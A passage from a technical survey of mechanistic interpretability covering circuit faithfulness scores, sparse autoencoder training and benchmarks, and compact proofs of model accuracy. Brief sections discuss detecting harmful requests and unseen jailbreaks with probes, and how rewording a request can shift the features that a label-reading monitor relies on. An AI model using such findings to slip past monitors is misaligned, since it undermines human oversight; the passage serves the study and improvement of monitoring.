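The algorithm averaged its scores over all the prompts, so the mixed circuit combined edges from the circuits for the two tasks. Of its edges, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 28% in both. Someone who saw only the last row might think that one mechanism handled both tasks.

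The same can happen within what researchers consider one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, such as an IOI sentence with three people instead of two. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. In one model, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 on retrieving the eighth object. The proposed remedy is to group prompts by their edge scores and then search for a circuit for each group. Researchers still have to test whether the prompts in a group share a mechanism.

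Both studies relied on *transfer tests*, which check whether a circuit found on one set of prompts works on another. Comparing edges was much less informative. In Rai and colleagues' experiments, median edge overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for those that transferred in only one. A program can run transfer tests without help, but someone has to think of the variants, or at least decide which prompts belong to the same task.

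### Scoring a single prompt

Averaging over many prompts hides differences between them, but scoring a circuit on a single prompt can produce extreme values. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, looked for the circuit behind a model's answer to one exam question. Their metric was the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. For one marketing question, the full model scored −0.04 on the original and −0.16 on the counterfactual version, and the circuit scored 0.10. The circuit's normalized faithfulness, calculated from unrounded scores, was 2.15, mainly because the formula divides by the gap between the model's two scores, which was only 0.12. Another circuit's normalized faithfulness was −1.57.

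They proposed a bounded alternative, normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF), which can be written in terms of the usual score f:

NDF = 1 − min(|1 − f|, 1)

A score of 1 stays at 1, scores of 0.8 and 1.2 both become 0.8, and anything below 0 or above 2 becomes 0. This stops extreme values from dominating an average, but it doesn't correct for a badly chosen comparison. On a third question, the model did better on the counterfactual version (0.39) than on the original (0.17), yet the circuit still got a fairly high NDF of 0.68. CircuitKIT, Seth and colleagues' software library, treats such cases as invalid because the gap has the wrong sign, which seems safer.

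Wu and Barez used NDF and a method that samples many candidate circuits. They found that 1.3% of a model's edges could recover about 60% of its behavior on an average question from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. This is encouraging for explaining individual answers, but we can't tell from one prompt's score whether the circuit would still be faithful if the question were reworded.

### Using several tests

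Since no single score is reliable, Seth and colleagues built six tests into CircuitKIT:

| Test | What the program calculates |
|---|---|
| Causal patching | Normalized faithfulness with counterfactual activations outside the circuit |
| Ablation | Normalized faithfulness with zeros or averages outside the circuit |
| Stability | Components in both of two circuits found on different samples / components in either |
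| Robustness | Circuit's score on altered prompts / its score on the original prompts |
| Baseline comparison | Circuit's score / score of a random circuit of the same size |
| Generalization | Circuit's score on a related task / its score on the original task |

The tests can disagree sharply. For IOI in Gemma-2 2B, the circuit that EAP-IG found had a perfect causal patching score of 1.00, so a researcher who ran only that test would have had no reason to doubt it. With zero ablation, the circuit scored only 0.24, and its result was just 1.2 times that of a random circuit.

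A low stability score doesn't refute a circuit, because the copying experiments suggest that an unstable circuit can still perform the right computation. It is a reason to run the search again and compare the results. None of the six tests measures completeness as Wang and colleagues defined it, and a circuit that combines two mechanisms could pass them all.

Agreement between scores doesn't guarantee a correct choice either. Geng and colleagues made 15,948 comparisons between pairs of circuits from the search algorithms on the Human suite, counting each type of ablation separately. In 1,354 comparisons (8.5%), KL divergence, the logit difference and the difference in probabilities all gave the worse circuit the better score, but choosing the worse circuit lost at least five points in only 144 of them. Using several scores together seems to catch most large errors but not the small ones.

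Testing a circuit on prompts that the search never used is also useful, because it compares the circuit's answers with the model's own and can reveal weaknesses in published circuits. In Geng and colleagues' held-out trials, the IOI circuit gave the model's answer 99% of the time. The published circuit for completing Python documentation did so only 34% of the time, and circuits from three of the four algorithms did slightly better than that on average.

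### What a search can optimize

An automated search can reasonably look for the circuit whose output differs least from the full model's at a fixed number of edges, using edge-level evaluation and activations from real prompts. KL divergence is a better measure of that difference than the logit difference, which gives a circuit a higher score for outperforming the model. A program can safely generate and score thousands of candidate circuits.

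The program should then choose among the best candidates using new prompts and tests that were not part of the search, because tests it had optimized for would not be independent. If two candidates' scores differ by only about a point, it should report both. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. Researchers can also try the whole procedure on models with known circuits to measure how often it selects the wrong edges.

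The result is a set of edges that is sufficient for a behavior on the prompts tested, under the ablation used. A program can establish this sufficiency by itself, but finding out whether the edges form one mechanism or several depends on which prompts someone thought to compare.

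## Training sparse dictionaries and measuring their quality

Most of the circuits described so far consist of whole attention heads and MLP layers, and a single head or layer can do several unrelated jobs. Researchers who want smaller parts usually train a sparse dictionary, which rebuilds each activation from a few learned features. A program can train the dictionary and calculate standard scores for it, so this is one of the easiest subtasks to automate, but a good score doesn't show that the model uses the features.

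### Why one neuron responds to several things

Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to represent three concepts: chess, wine and tax law. Chess could have the direction (1, 0), wine (0, 1) and tax law (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron then responds to both chess and tax law, which are unrelated.

This is an example of superposition, which works as long as the concepts seldom occur together. A text about tax law produces the activation (0.6, 0.8). A text partly about chess and partly about wine could produce the same activation, but such texts are rare, so later layers can safely treat the activation as tax law.

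A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the usual kind of sparse dictionary, is likewise trained to favor explanations that use few directions. Here it would represent (0.6, 0.8) with one feature, tax law, rather than two.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature values, most of them zero, and the decoder turns that list back into an activation. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic version as:

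features = ReLU(encoder matrix × activation + encoder bias)

reconstruction = decoder matrix × features + decoder bias

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature values

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the decoder matrix is one feature's direction. An SAE has many more features than the activation has numbers. For example, one SAE for GPT-2 Small has 24,576 features for activations of 768 numbers.

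The last term of the loss is an L1 penalty weighted by λ. In the example, tax law at strength 1 rebuilds the activation perfectly, and so do chess at 0.6 and wine at 0.8 together. The penalty is λ × 1.0 for tax law and λ × 1.4 for chess and wine, so training favors tax law.

Other SAEs limit the number of active features in different ways, and *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawbacks of each. An L1 penalty penalizes the total strength of the features, which also makes the active ones weaker than they should be. TopK keeps only the *k* largest feature values for each token, so the other features get no gradient and may stay untrained. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, but training can only approximate the gradient at the jump.

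*Transcoders* and *crosscoders* have the same basic structure as SAEs. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, so it can replace the layer when researchers trace a circuit. A crosscoder uses one set of features to reconstruct activations from several layers or several models, so researchers can follow a feature across layers or compare two versions of a model.

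### Scores that a script can optimize

The most common scores measure how well a dictionary reconstructs activations and how few features it uses to do so. Researchers often convert the reconstruction error to *explained variance*, the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction accounts for. They also report L0, the average number of active features per token.

A third score, *loss recovered*, measures how well the model still predicts text when a program replaces an activation with its reconstruction. The loss here is the model's usual prediction loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability:

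loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 3.0, setting the activation to zero raises it to 10.0, and using the reconstruction gives 3.35. The loss recovered is (10.0 − 3.35) / (10.0 − 3.0) = 0.95. This score is so high only because setting the activation to zero raises the loss so much. The reconstruction still lowers the typical probability of the correct token from 5.0% (a loss of 3.0) to 3.5% (a loss of 3.35).

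Training a dictionary is ordinary optimization. The data are the model's own activations, so nobody has to label anything, and gradient descent reduces a loss that the program can calculate exactly. A script can train dictionaries of different sizes and types and compare their scores. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of seven types. Yin and colleagues improved existing SAEs by replacing the fixed function in the encoder with a trainable one, and each run took about 4 to 25 minutes on one consumer GPU.

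A person still chooses the model, the layer, the text and how many features should be active. A larger number of active features improves reconstruction but often makes the features harder to understand. Karvonen and colleagues found no number that was best for every purpose and suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dictionary with unlimited features could have a separate feature for each activation. It would then reconstruct every activation perfectly with only one active feature, so its reconstruction and sparsity scores would be ideal even though it explained nothing.

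Real dictionaries have a subtler problem called *feature absorption*. Every pig is a mammal, so both the "pig" feature and the "mammal" feature should activate on the word "pig". But the dictionary can use one fewer active feature if "pig" covers both meanings and "mammal" activates only for other mammals. This improves the sparsity score, but someone who used the "mammal" feature to find mentions of mammals would miss the pigs.

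To compare dictionaries with ground truth, researchers generate artificial activations from a known list of features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four leading SAE types recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The percentages could differ for a real language model, but the experiment shows that explained variance can be fairly high even when an SAE misses most of the true features.

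Explained variance can also overstate how well an SAE reconstructs activations. Language models produce a few extremely large activations, which can put nearly all the variance along one direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance. But about 99.9% of that variance lay along a single direction, and the SAEs failed to explain 33% of the variance outside it.

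The proposed remedy is to remove this direction before training and add it back to the finished reconstruction. This reduced the error outside the direction by 33.9% for Qwen, but by only 0.8–4.9% for the other models tested. A script can report the error along the direction and the error outside it separately, even without retraining.

### SAEBench and its audit

SAEBench supplements the standard scores with tests closer to what people want from a dictionary. *Sparse probing* measures how well a classifier can recognize a concept, such as a person's profession, from only a few features. Another test, RAVEL, checks, for example, whether changing some features can make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak.

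Karvonen and colleagues concluded that "gains on proxy metrics do not reliably translate to better practical performance". Their main example is the Matryoshka SAE, which learns features at several levels of detail by training smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. It reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK did, but at the usual levels of sparsity it did best on five of the eight metrics. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction for every type of SAE but made most types worse at keeping concepts separate.

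But the practical tests are proxies too, and some are poor. Chanin (2026) audited six of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and recommends abandoning two. *Spurious correlation removal* tests whether deleting a few features stops a biased classifier from using gender to guess a profession. *Targeted probe perturbation* tests whether deleting the features for one category leaves the classifiers for other categories intact.

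Scores on these tests fell as training continued when 500 features were deleted, as if training made the SAEs worse. On artificial data, the first test at its usual setting also ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. Both tests were among the five that favored Matryoshka SAEs, so the case for Matryoshka SAEs is weaker than it first appeared. RAVEL, sparse probing and a test for absorption still support it.

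The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, but even it did not reliably separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each from three random starting points (seeds). Only seven of 34 metrics showed a difference between the variants that he could confidently distinguish from chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other metrics, a different variant scored best with each seed.

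An automated script that trains each dictionary variant once and keeps the best may just be choosing the one with the luckiest random seed. It should train several copies of each variant with different seeds and treat small differences between variants as ties.

### Features that change with the random seed

A more basic control is to train a dictionary on a network that has learned nothing. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) did this with a randomly initialized copy of GPT-2. A language model could still write feature labels that predicted fairly well where the features would be active, as Heap and colleagues had found in 2025. This can happen because even a random network gives different words different activations, so a feature can respond consistently to one word.

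The researchers could, however, distinguish the trained network by whether the same features came back when they repeated the training. For their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and varying only the random starting weights. They counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, or an angle of about 45 degrees or less.

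On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to this average. About half were *stable*, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5%. On the random network, the share of stable features collapsed. The result also depended on the type of SAE:

| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
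|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

A script that chose by explained variance would pick TopK, the least reproducible of these. More training helped at first, but about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Removing the unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features' labels tended to describe pieces of words, capital letters or punctuation, while the labels of stable features more often described phrases and broader meanings.

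Together, though, the unstable features occupied a region of the activation space, called a *subspace*, that was much the same from one run to the next, so they were not just noise. Two SAEs can divide the same subspace into different features.

To test whether this could cause the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues generated activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in the same two-dimensional plane. The SAEs found the other 80 features in nearly every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. This shows that a shared subspace is enough to make features unstable, though unstable features in real models may have other causes.

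Delisle and Tan appear to contradict the finding that unstable features matter less. They ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

The two results are compatible because Delisle and Tan's finding concerns the top of the ranking. Many of the top features together reconstruct the single direction that holds most of the variance, and each run uses different features to do this. These features make up only about 1% of the dictionary. Across all features, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation. Gerasimov and colleagues also rescaled the activations before training, which may have reduced the problem.

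Still, researchers often use such rankings to decide which features to study, so they could end up studying features that appear in only one training run. Delisle and Tan's remedy, removing the dominant direction before training, works better for this problem than it did for reconstruction. With it, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features in the affected models had a match in another run.

A script can also use repeated training to build a better dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from several runs, kept the most reproducible ones and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. This method takes several times as much computation but no additional human judgment.

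### Do dictionaries help with practical tasks?

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They compared the SAEs with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in the original activation. Some requests contained jailbreaks, text meant to get past the model's safeguards. The final test used jailbreaks that the classifiers hadn't seen in training.

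The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on new jailbreaks. A classifier that used one SAE feature couldn't fit even its training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. The team had hoped that limiting a classifier to a few meaningful features would make it less likely to rely on accidental patterns, and therefore better at handling new jailbreaks.

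Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe that read the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one that read the original activation, which suggests that the SAE discarded useful information. Partly because of these results, the team made SAE research a lower priority.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that SAE-based classifiers did worse than ordinary logistic regression under several difficult conditions, including scarce data and wrong labels. In a post about the work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warned that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

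One reply to Smith and colleagues was that they had actually tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. On this view, the failure is stronger evidence of the limits of interpretability in general than of problems with SAEs, and there had been little reason to expect interpretability to help with this task. The team acknowledged that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE could be working as intended.

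These are good reasons not to conclude that the features are wrong. But the linear probe is still the right choice for detecting harmful requests, because it works better and takes less compute.

Smith and colleagues did find the SAEs useful for checking their data. They used the features to discover that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets, and corrected this before comparing the classifiers. Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simpler methods, though they don't rule out that SAEs have other uses. Smith and colleagues still expect SAEs to help researchers investigate puzzling behavior when they don't know what to look for. A linear probe can't do this, because someone has to choose the concept first.

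### Small changes in wording

Someone might also use a dictionary to monitor a model, by reading the labels of the active features and blocking a request if the labels look dangerous. This works only if the features don't change whenever someone rephrases the request. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested for such changes with nine sets of SAEs and transcoders for five models.

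For each sentence, they chose a target word and wrote variants by replacing one earlier word with a synonym. They ran the model on all the variants and recorded its activations at the target word. They then noted the smallest and largest value of each number in the activation. These ranges define a box that contains every recorded activation. Finally, a program searched the box for a point where the 20 strongest features differed as much as possible from those of the original sentence:

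overlap = features in both top-20 lists / features in at least one of the lists

In the worst layer of the GPT-2 SAE, the overlap fell to 0.27, which means that the lists had only eight or nine features in common. The other eight sets of dictionaries had worst-layer overlaps between 0.37 and 0.70. Larger changes to the sentence lowered the overlap further:

| Change to the sentence | GPT-2 SAE | GPT-2 transcoder | Gemma 2 2B SAE |
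|---|---|---|---|
| One word replaced | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| All content words before the target replaced | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Sentence rephrased by a language model | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

These results come from a search for the worst point in the box, and swapping in a synonym may never produce that point. For example, if one synonym raises the first number in an activation and another raises the second, the box also contains a point where both are high, even if no variant produces it. The actual variants may therefore keep many more of their features than these results suggest.

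The same caution applies to the paper's opening example, a request to culture a sample with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight strongest features had labels related to biology, and all four left the top eight in the attack. Ladner and Althoff give replacing "someone" with "somebody" as an example of a permitted change. But the features left the top eight at a point the program found in the box, and the paper doesn't show that rewording the sentence had this effect.

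On real sentences, replacing one word with a synonym also changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases. An accurate dictionary should show different features when the model processes two sentences differently, so some of the lost overlap may be correct.

Because a search can't rule out a worse case than the one it finds, Ladner and Althoff also used a verifier, a program that calculates an upper limit on the reconstruction error for every point in the box at once. It typically took about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop. They then retrained a GPT-2 SAE to lower this limit, which fell by about 90%. The average number of active features also fell, from 74.4 to 13.9.

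Retraining made the SAE better in the worst case over a large range of activations, but less accurate at reconstructing the original sentences. Its guarantee was also weaker close to the original activation. When each number could change by only 0.01, retraining raised the typical error limit from 11.0 to 30.4.

A smaller error limit also did little to keep the features the same. The verifier can guarantee that a feature stays in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could exceed its lowest possible value. Even after retraining, only two or three of the original 20 features passed this test. The others may also stay in the top 20, but the verifier couldn't prove it.

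Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to GPT-2 itself, because its predictions also change with the wording. That is plausible, but some of the failures could also occur because the box includes points that don't correspond to real sentences. For a monitor that reads labels, the guarantee about features matters more than the one about reconstruction error, but the feature guarantee is still very weak. Both guarantees cover only one layer at a time. To connect the guarantees across layers into one for the whole model, the researchers would need larger boxes, about five times larger at the layer they retrained.

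## Formal proofs and numerical estimates of model behavior

The error limits that Ladner and Althoff prove for sparse dictionaries cover one layer at a time. Other researchers have tried to prove how well a whole model does its task. Running the model on every possible input and counting the right answers gives its exact accuracy, but this quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed using interpretability to find shorter proofs. Someone who knows how a model works should be able to rule out many mistakes at once instead of checking each input. The length of the proof, and how much it establishes, then indicate how good the explanation of the model is.

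### A transformer that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues tested this on a task called Max-of-4, in which a small transformer reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63, each a single token, and must output the largest. The transformer has one layer with one attention head and no MLP layer. The researchers trained it with 151 different random seeds, and the resulting models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

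The researchers reverse-engineered one of these models with ordinary interpretability methods, then confirmed that the others work the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. If the input is 12, 60, 58 and 5, the weight on 60 is about 12 times the weight on 58, and the weights on 12 and 5 are practically zero. About 92% of what the head copies therefore comes from 60, so the model outputs 60. The order of the numbers hardly matters, since average accuracy stayed above 99.9% when the researchers removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on position.

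### The two parts of a proof

Each proof consists of a program and an argument. The program takes a model's weights and calculates a number. The argument establishes that this number is never higher than the model's real accuracy, whatever the weights are:

program's result for a model ≤ that model's accuracy

Running the program on a particular model then proves a lower bound on that model's accuracy. The run makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by its number of arithmetic operations.

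The argument covers every possible set of weights, so the bound holds even if the explanation behind the program is wrong. For example, if the program relies on the model attending to large numbers when it actually attends to small ones, the program would return a low bound, which is weak but still true.

Finding a proof can also take much more work than checking it. Some of the proofs use a table of how far the other numbers must be below the largest before the model is certain to answer correctly. Filling in this table with a simple method takes longer than running the model on every input, but checking a finished table is quick. A language model could guess the entries, and a bad guess would only weaken the bound.

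A mistake in the general argument, however, could make the bound false. The paper presents this argument as ordinary written mathematics, some of it only sketched, so a reader has to check it. The argument also covers only exact arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues left the rounding that computers do to future work. A program could check the argument if someone wrote it in a language for machine-checked proofs, such as Lean, which Ladner and Althoff used to formalize parts of their own work.

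### What a shorter proof costs

To shorten a proof, researchers have to stop calculating some of what the model does. They must then give the unexplained parts the values that would hurt the model most, because otherwise the bound might be too high. Gross and colleagues call this *pessimal ablation*, since ordinary ablation doesn't require worst-case values.

They wrote 102 versions of the proof, and three of them show the trade-off:

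| Proof | What the program checks | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | All 64^4 inputs, or about 16.8 million | 2^47 (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | Pairs of numbers, with worst-case assumptions about the rest | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |

The cubic proof requires computation that grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, and it relies on the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. For the input 10, 30, 60, 20, the program checks simpler inputs that also end in 20 and have 60 as their largest number, but whose remaining numbers are either all 10 or all 30. If the model answers "60" on all of these, it must also be right on the original input, because averaging can't produce a wrong answer when 10 and 30 appear together.

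The subcubic proof also uses the finding that attention rises with the size of the number. Numbers well below the largest get so little attention that what the head copies from them has little effect. The program can therefore cover them all at once by assuming the most harmful one.

It also finds the worst case for different parts of the model separately and adds the results, which can be too pessimistic. Suppose one part of a model adds 0 to the right answer's lead for some tokens and 10 for others, while another part adds 0 and −10 for the same tokens, so their effects always cancel out. The worst case is 0 for the first part and −10 for the second, so a proof that treats them separately must allow for a loss of 10. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the average effect of one part into the other before looking for the worst cases. Without this step, the subcubic proof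 guaranteed 34.9% accuracy instead of 70.2%, for about the same number of operations. The step only helps if the researcher knows which parts vary with which tokens.

Across all the proofs, those that used more understanding of the model were shorter but gave looser bounds. But among proofs of the same kind, the bound was tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely. This relationship was noisy, and even where it was clearest, how closely a model matched the explanation accounted for only 41% of the variation in the bounds.

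Shorter proofs become more valuable as inputs get longer. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, a brute-force proof would be infeasible because it would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average, well below the roughly 99.5% estimated by sampling.

### How noise makes a bound useless

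Part of the lost accuracy comes from small irregularities in the weights, or *noise*, that the explanation doesn't cover. The head's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main pattern from each, leaving four matrices that looked random. In the model they studied most closely, the product of these leftovers shifts the comparison between two numbers by at most 1.85. This is harmless because raising a number by 1 changes its score by about 7 on the same scale.

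But multiplying out the matrices is the expensive step that a short proof has to avoid. The program has to work out a limit from the size of each matrix instead:

| How the program limits the noise | Largest possible shift |
|---|---|
| Multiplies the matrices and looks at the result | 1.85 |
| Combines the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Combines a cruder measure of each matrix's size that is faster to calculate | 2,732 |

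A shift of 2,732 would outweigh a difference of about 390 between two numbers, and the largest difference in this task is 63, so with that limit the program couldn't rule out that the head ignores size altogether. The resulting accuracy bound would be *vacuous*, or too weak to be useful. Gross and colleagues devised a better technique that lowered the limit to 5.67, but a proof using its fastest version guaranteed only about 28% accuracy.

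The noise could reach 2,732 only if all four matrices lined up in the worst way. They don't, but the researchers know of no short argument that shows this, and they suspect that often there is none. The difficulty would be worse in a model with dozens of layers, since each layer could magnify the possible error from the one before.

A bound may therefore be weak because the explanation is wrong or incomplete, or because the noise is hard to bound even though the explanation is right about everything important. Gross and colleagues lean toward attributing weak bounds to flaws in the explanation, and regard problems with the proofs as problems with understanding the network.

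### Choosing between rival explanations

Later work applied compact proofs to slightly harder tasks, such as modular addition, in which 9 + 5 gives 2 on a 12-hour clock. Earlier researchers had explained most of a small transformer that does this, but they treated its MLP layer as a black box. Others had described the layer by running it on every input, which is accurate but no shorter than brute force. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains the layer as a form of numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding many small pieces.

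Another task is combining the elements of a group, such as working out the result of rearranging the same objects twice. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) reports that two teams had published contradictory explanations of the same model, although both appeared valid. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) presents a new explanation and uses compact proofs to test it. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound without a longer proof.

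Méloux and colleagues showed that many explanations can pass the same causal tests, and compact proofs could help researchers choose among them. Researchers can turn each explanation into a proof of the same length and see which proof gives the stronger guarantee. A weaker guarantee would be a reason to prefer the rival explanation, but not a refutation, since someone might write a better proof from the same explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they reflect many of the qualities that philosophers of science value in explanations, though Jaburi had also worked on the group proofs.

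### Generating proofs from a crosscoder

In all these cases, researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a way to avoid this. A script can train a crosscoder, whose features span several layers of a model. If someone wrote a general argument for turning a crosscoder into a proof, it would work for any model that has a crosscoder.

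The proof would go through the model layer by layer and limit how far the crosscoder's reconstruction can be from the real activations:

error limit at a layer = amplification × error limit at the previous layer + new error

A layer's amplification is the most it can magnify a difference in its input. If every layer could triple a difference and added a new error of 0.1, the limit on the total error would rise from 0.1 after the first layer to 0.4, 1.3, 4.0 and 12.1 after the next four.

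Interactions between features are one source of new error, because the proof assumes the model processes each feature alone and adds up the results. For example, a ReLU neuron that receives 2 from one feature and −1 from another outputs 1, but processing the features separately gives 2 + 0 = 2. The paper's method keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the others as error. In a standard crosscoder, the strongest feature supplies only about 30% of a neuron's total input from features, so the error is large.

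The researchers then trained crosscoders on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, adding a penalty on these interactions. The strongest feature's share rose to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. In the model's second layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of a penalized crosscoder's performance, compared with 10% for a standard one.

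Even with these improvements, the method gives useful bounds only for single MLP layers, not for a whole model. The researchers expect other ways of handling interactions to reduce the error. But even small errors could grow from layer to layer, as the noise did in Max-of-4.

### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a more limited claim, that a circuit gives nearly the same output as the full model. An ordinary faithfulness score tests this on a finite set of inputs. Their method covers every input in a continuous region, such as all the images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount. It offers three guarantees:

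- **Input robustness:** For every input in the region, the circuit's output stays within a chosen tolerance of the model's, while the components outside the circuit stay fixed at values such as zero.
- **Patching robustness:** On a given set of inputs, the circuit stays within the tolerance whichever values the outside components take, as long as some input in the region could produce them. The result therefore doesn't depend on a single choice of ablation.
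- **Minimality:** The circuit has no unnecessary components. This can mean several things, from a circuit that contains at least one essential component to one that is the smallest possible.

To certify input robustness, the program joins the full model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that gives both outputs for the same image. An existing verifier then calculates how far apart the two outputs could be. The search resembles ACDC, but it removes components rather than edges, and only if the verifier can certify the remaining circuit.

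Hadad and colleagues compared this with the same search using ordinary tests on sampled images. The components were neurons for the digits dataset and, for the other datasets, convolutional filters, which detect local image patterns.

| Images | Ordinary circuits that were robust | Ordinary circuit size | Certified circuit size | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
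| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the certified circuits were robust by construction, because the search never removes a component without a certificate. The more informative results are that most of the ordinary circuits failed and that the certified ones were only 2–26% larger. The certified search was much slower than the ordinary search, which took less than a second per circuit. Results for patching robustness were similar, with only 33–63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation passing the stricter test.

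The work on minimality also shows a weakness in searches that remove one component at a time. Suppose component A gives the right answer by itself, while B and C cancel each other out. Removing only B or only C leaves the other's effect uncancelled and breaks the circuit, so a search could keep all three even though A would be enough.

There are usually too many smaller circuits to test them all, but Hadad and colleagues found a shortcut that can sometimes prove a circuit is the smallest possible. If the model fails whenever components B and C are both missing, every faithful circuit must contain at least one of them. If the model also fails without component A, every faithful circuit must contain A too, and so has at least two components. If A and B together form a faithful circuit, no smaller circuit is faithful. A program can collect many such facts and calculate the smallest circuit size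 consistent with all of them.

This reasoning is valid only if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Ordinary scores don't guarantee that, but Hadad and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, input and patching robustness together guarantee it. Some of the circuits in their experiments matched the calculated minimum size, which proves that no smaller circuit would be sufficient.

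These are the strongest guarantees so far for circuits, but they apply only to small image classifiers because current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. Language would add a difficulty that images don't have, because a slightly altered token vector usually doesn't correspond to any word. A certificate also doesn't describe what the circuit computes, so somebody still has to work that out.

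### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, doubts that proofs will ever scale to large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to allow for every possible interaction between a network's parts, including accidental ones. Ruling out accidental interactions means proving that there is no hidden pattern, which mathematicians often cannot do. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although there is no known reason to expect anything else.

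ARC's alternative is a *heuristic explanation*, which is used to calculate a best guess on the assumption that there is no pattern unless someone has pointed one out. For Max-of-4, this means approximating the noise instead of assuming that it lines up in the worst way. ARC reports that its estimates for this kind of model came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did.

An estimate can be too high or too low if the model contains a pattern that nobody noticed, whereas a missed pattern only weakens the bound that a proof gives. People who rely on an estimate therefore have to trust that whoever produced it, whether a person or a program, searched thoroughly enough.

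ARC proposes *surprise accounting* as a way to measure how much a heuristic explanation explains. It counts surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly predicting a coin toss:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

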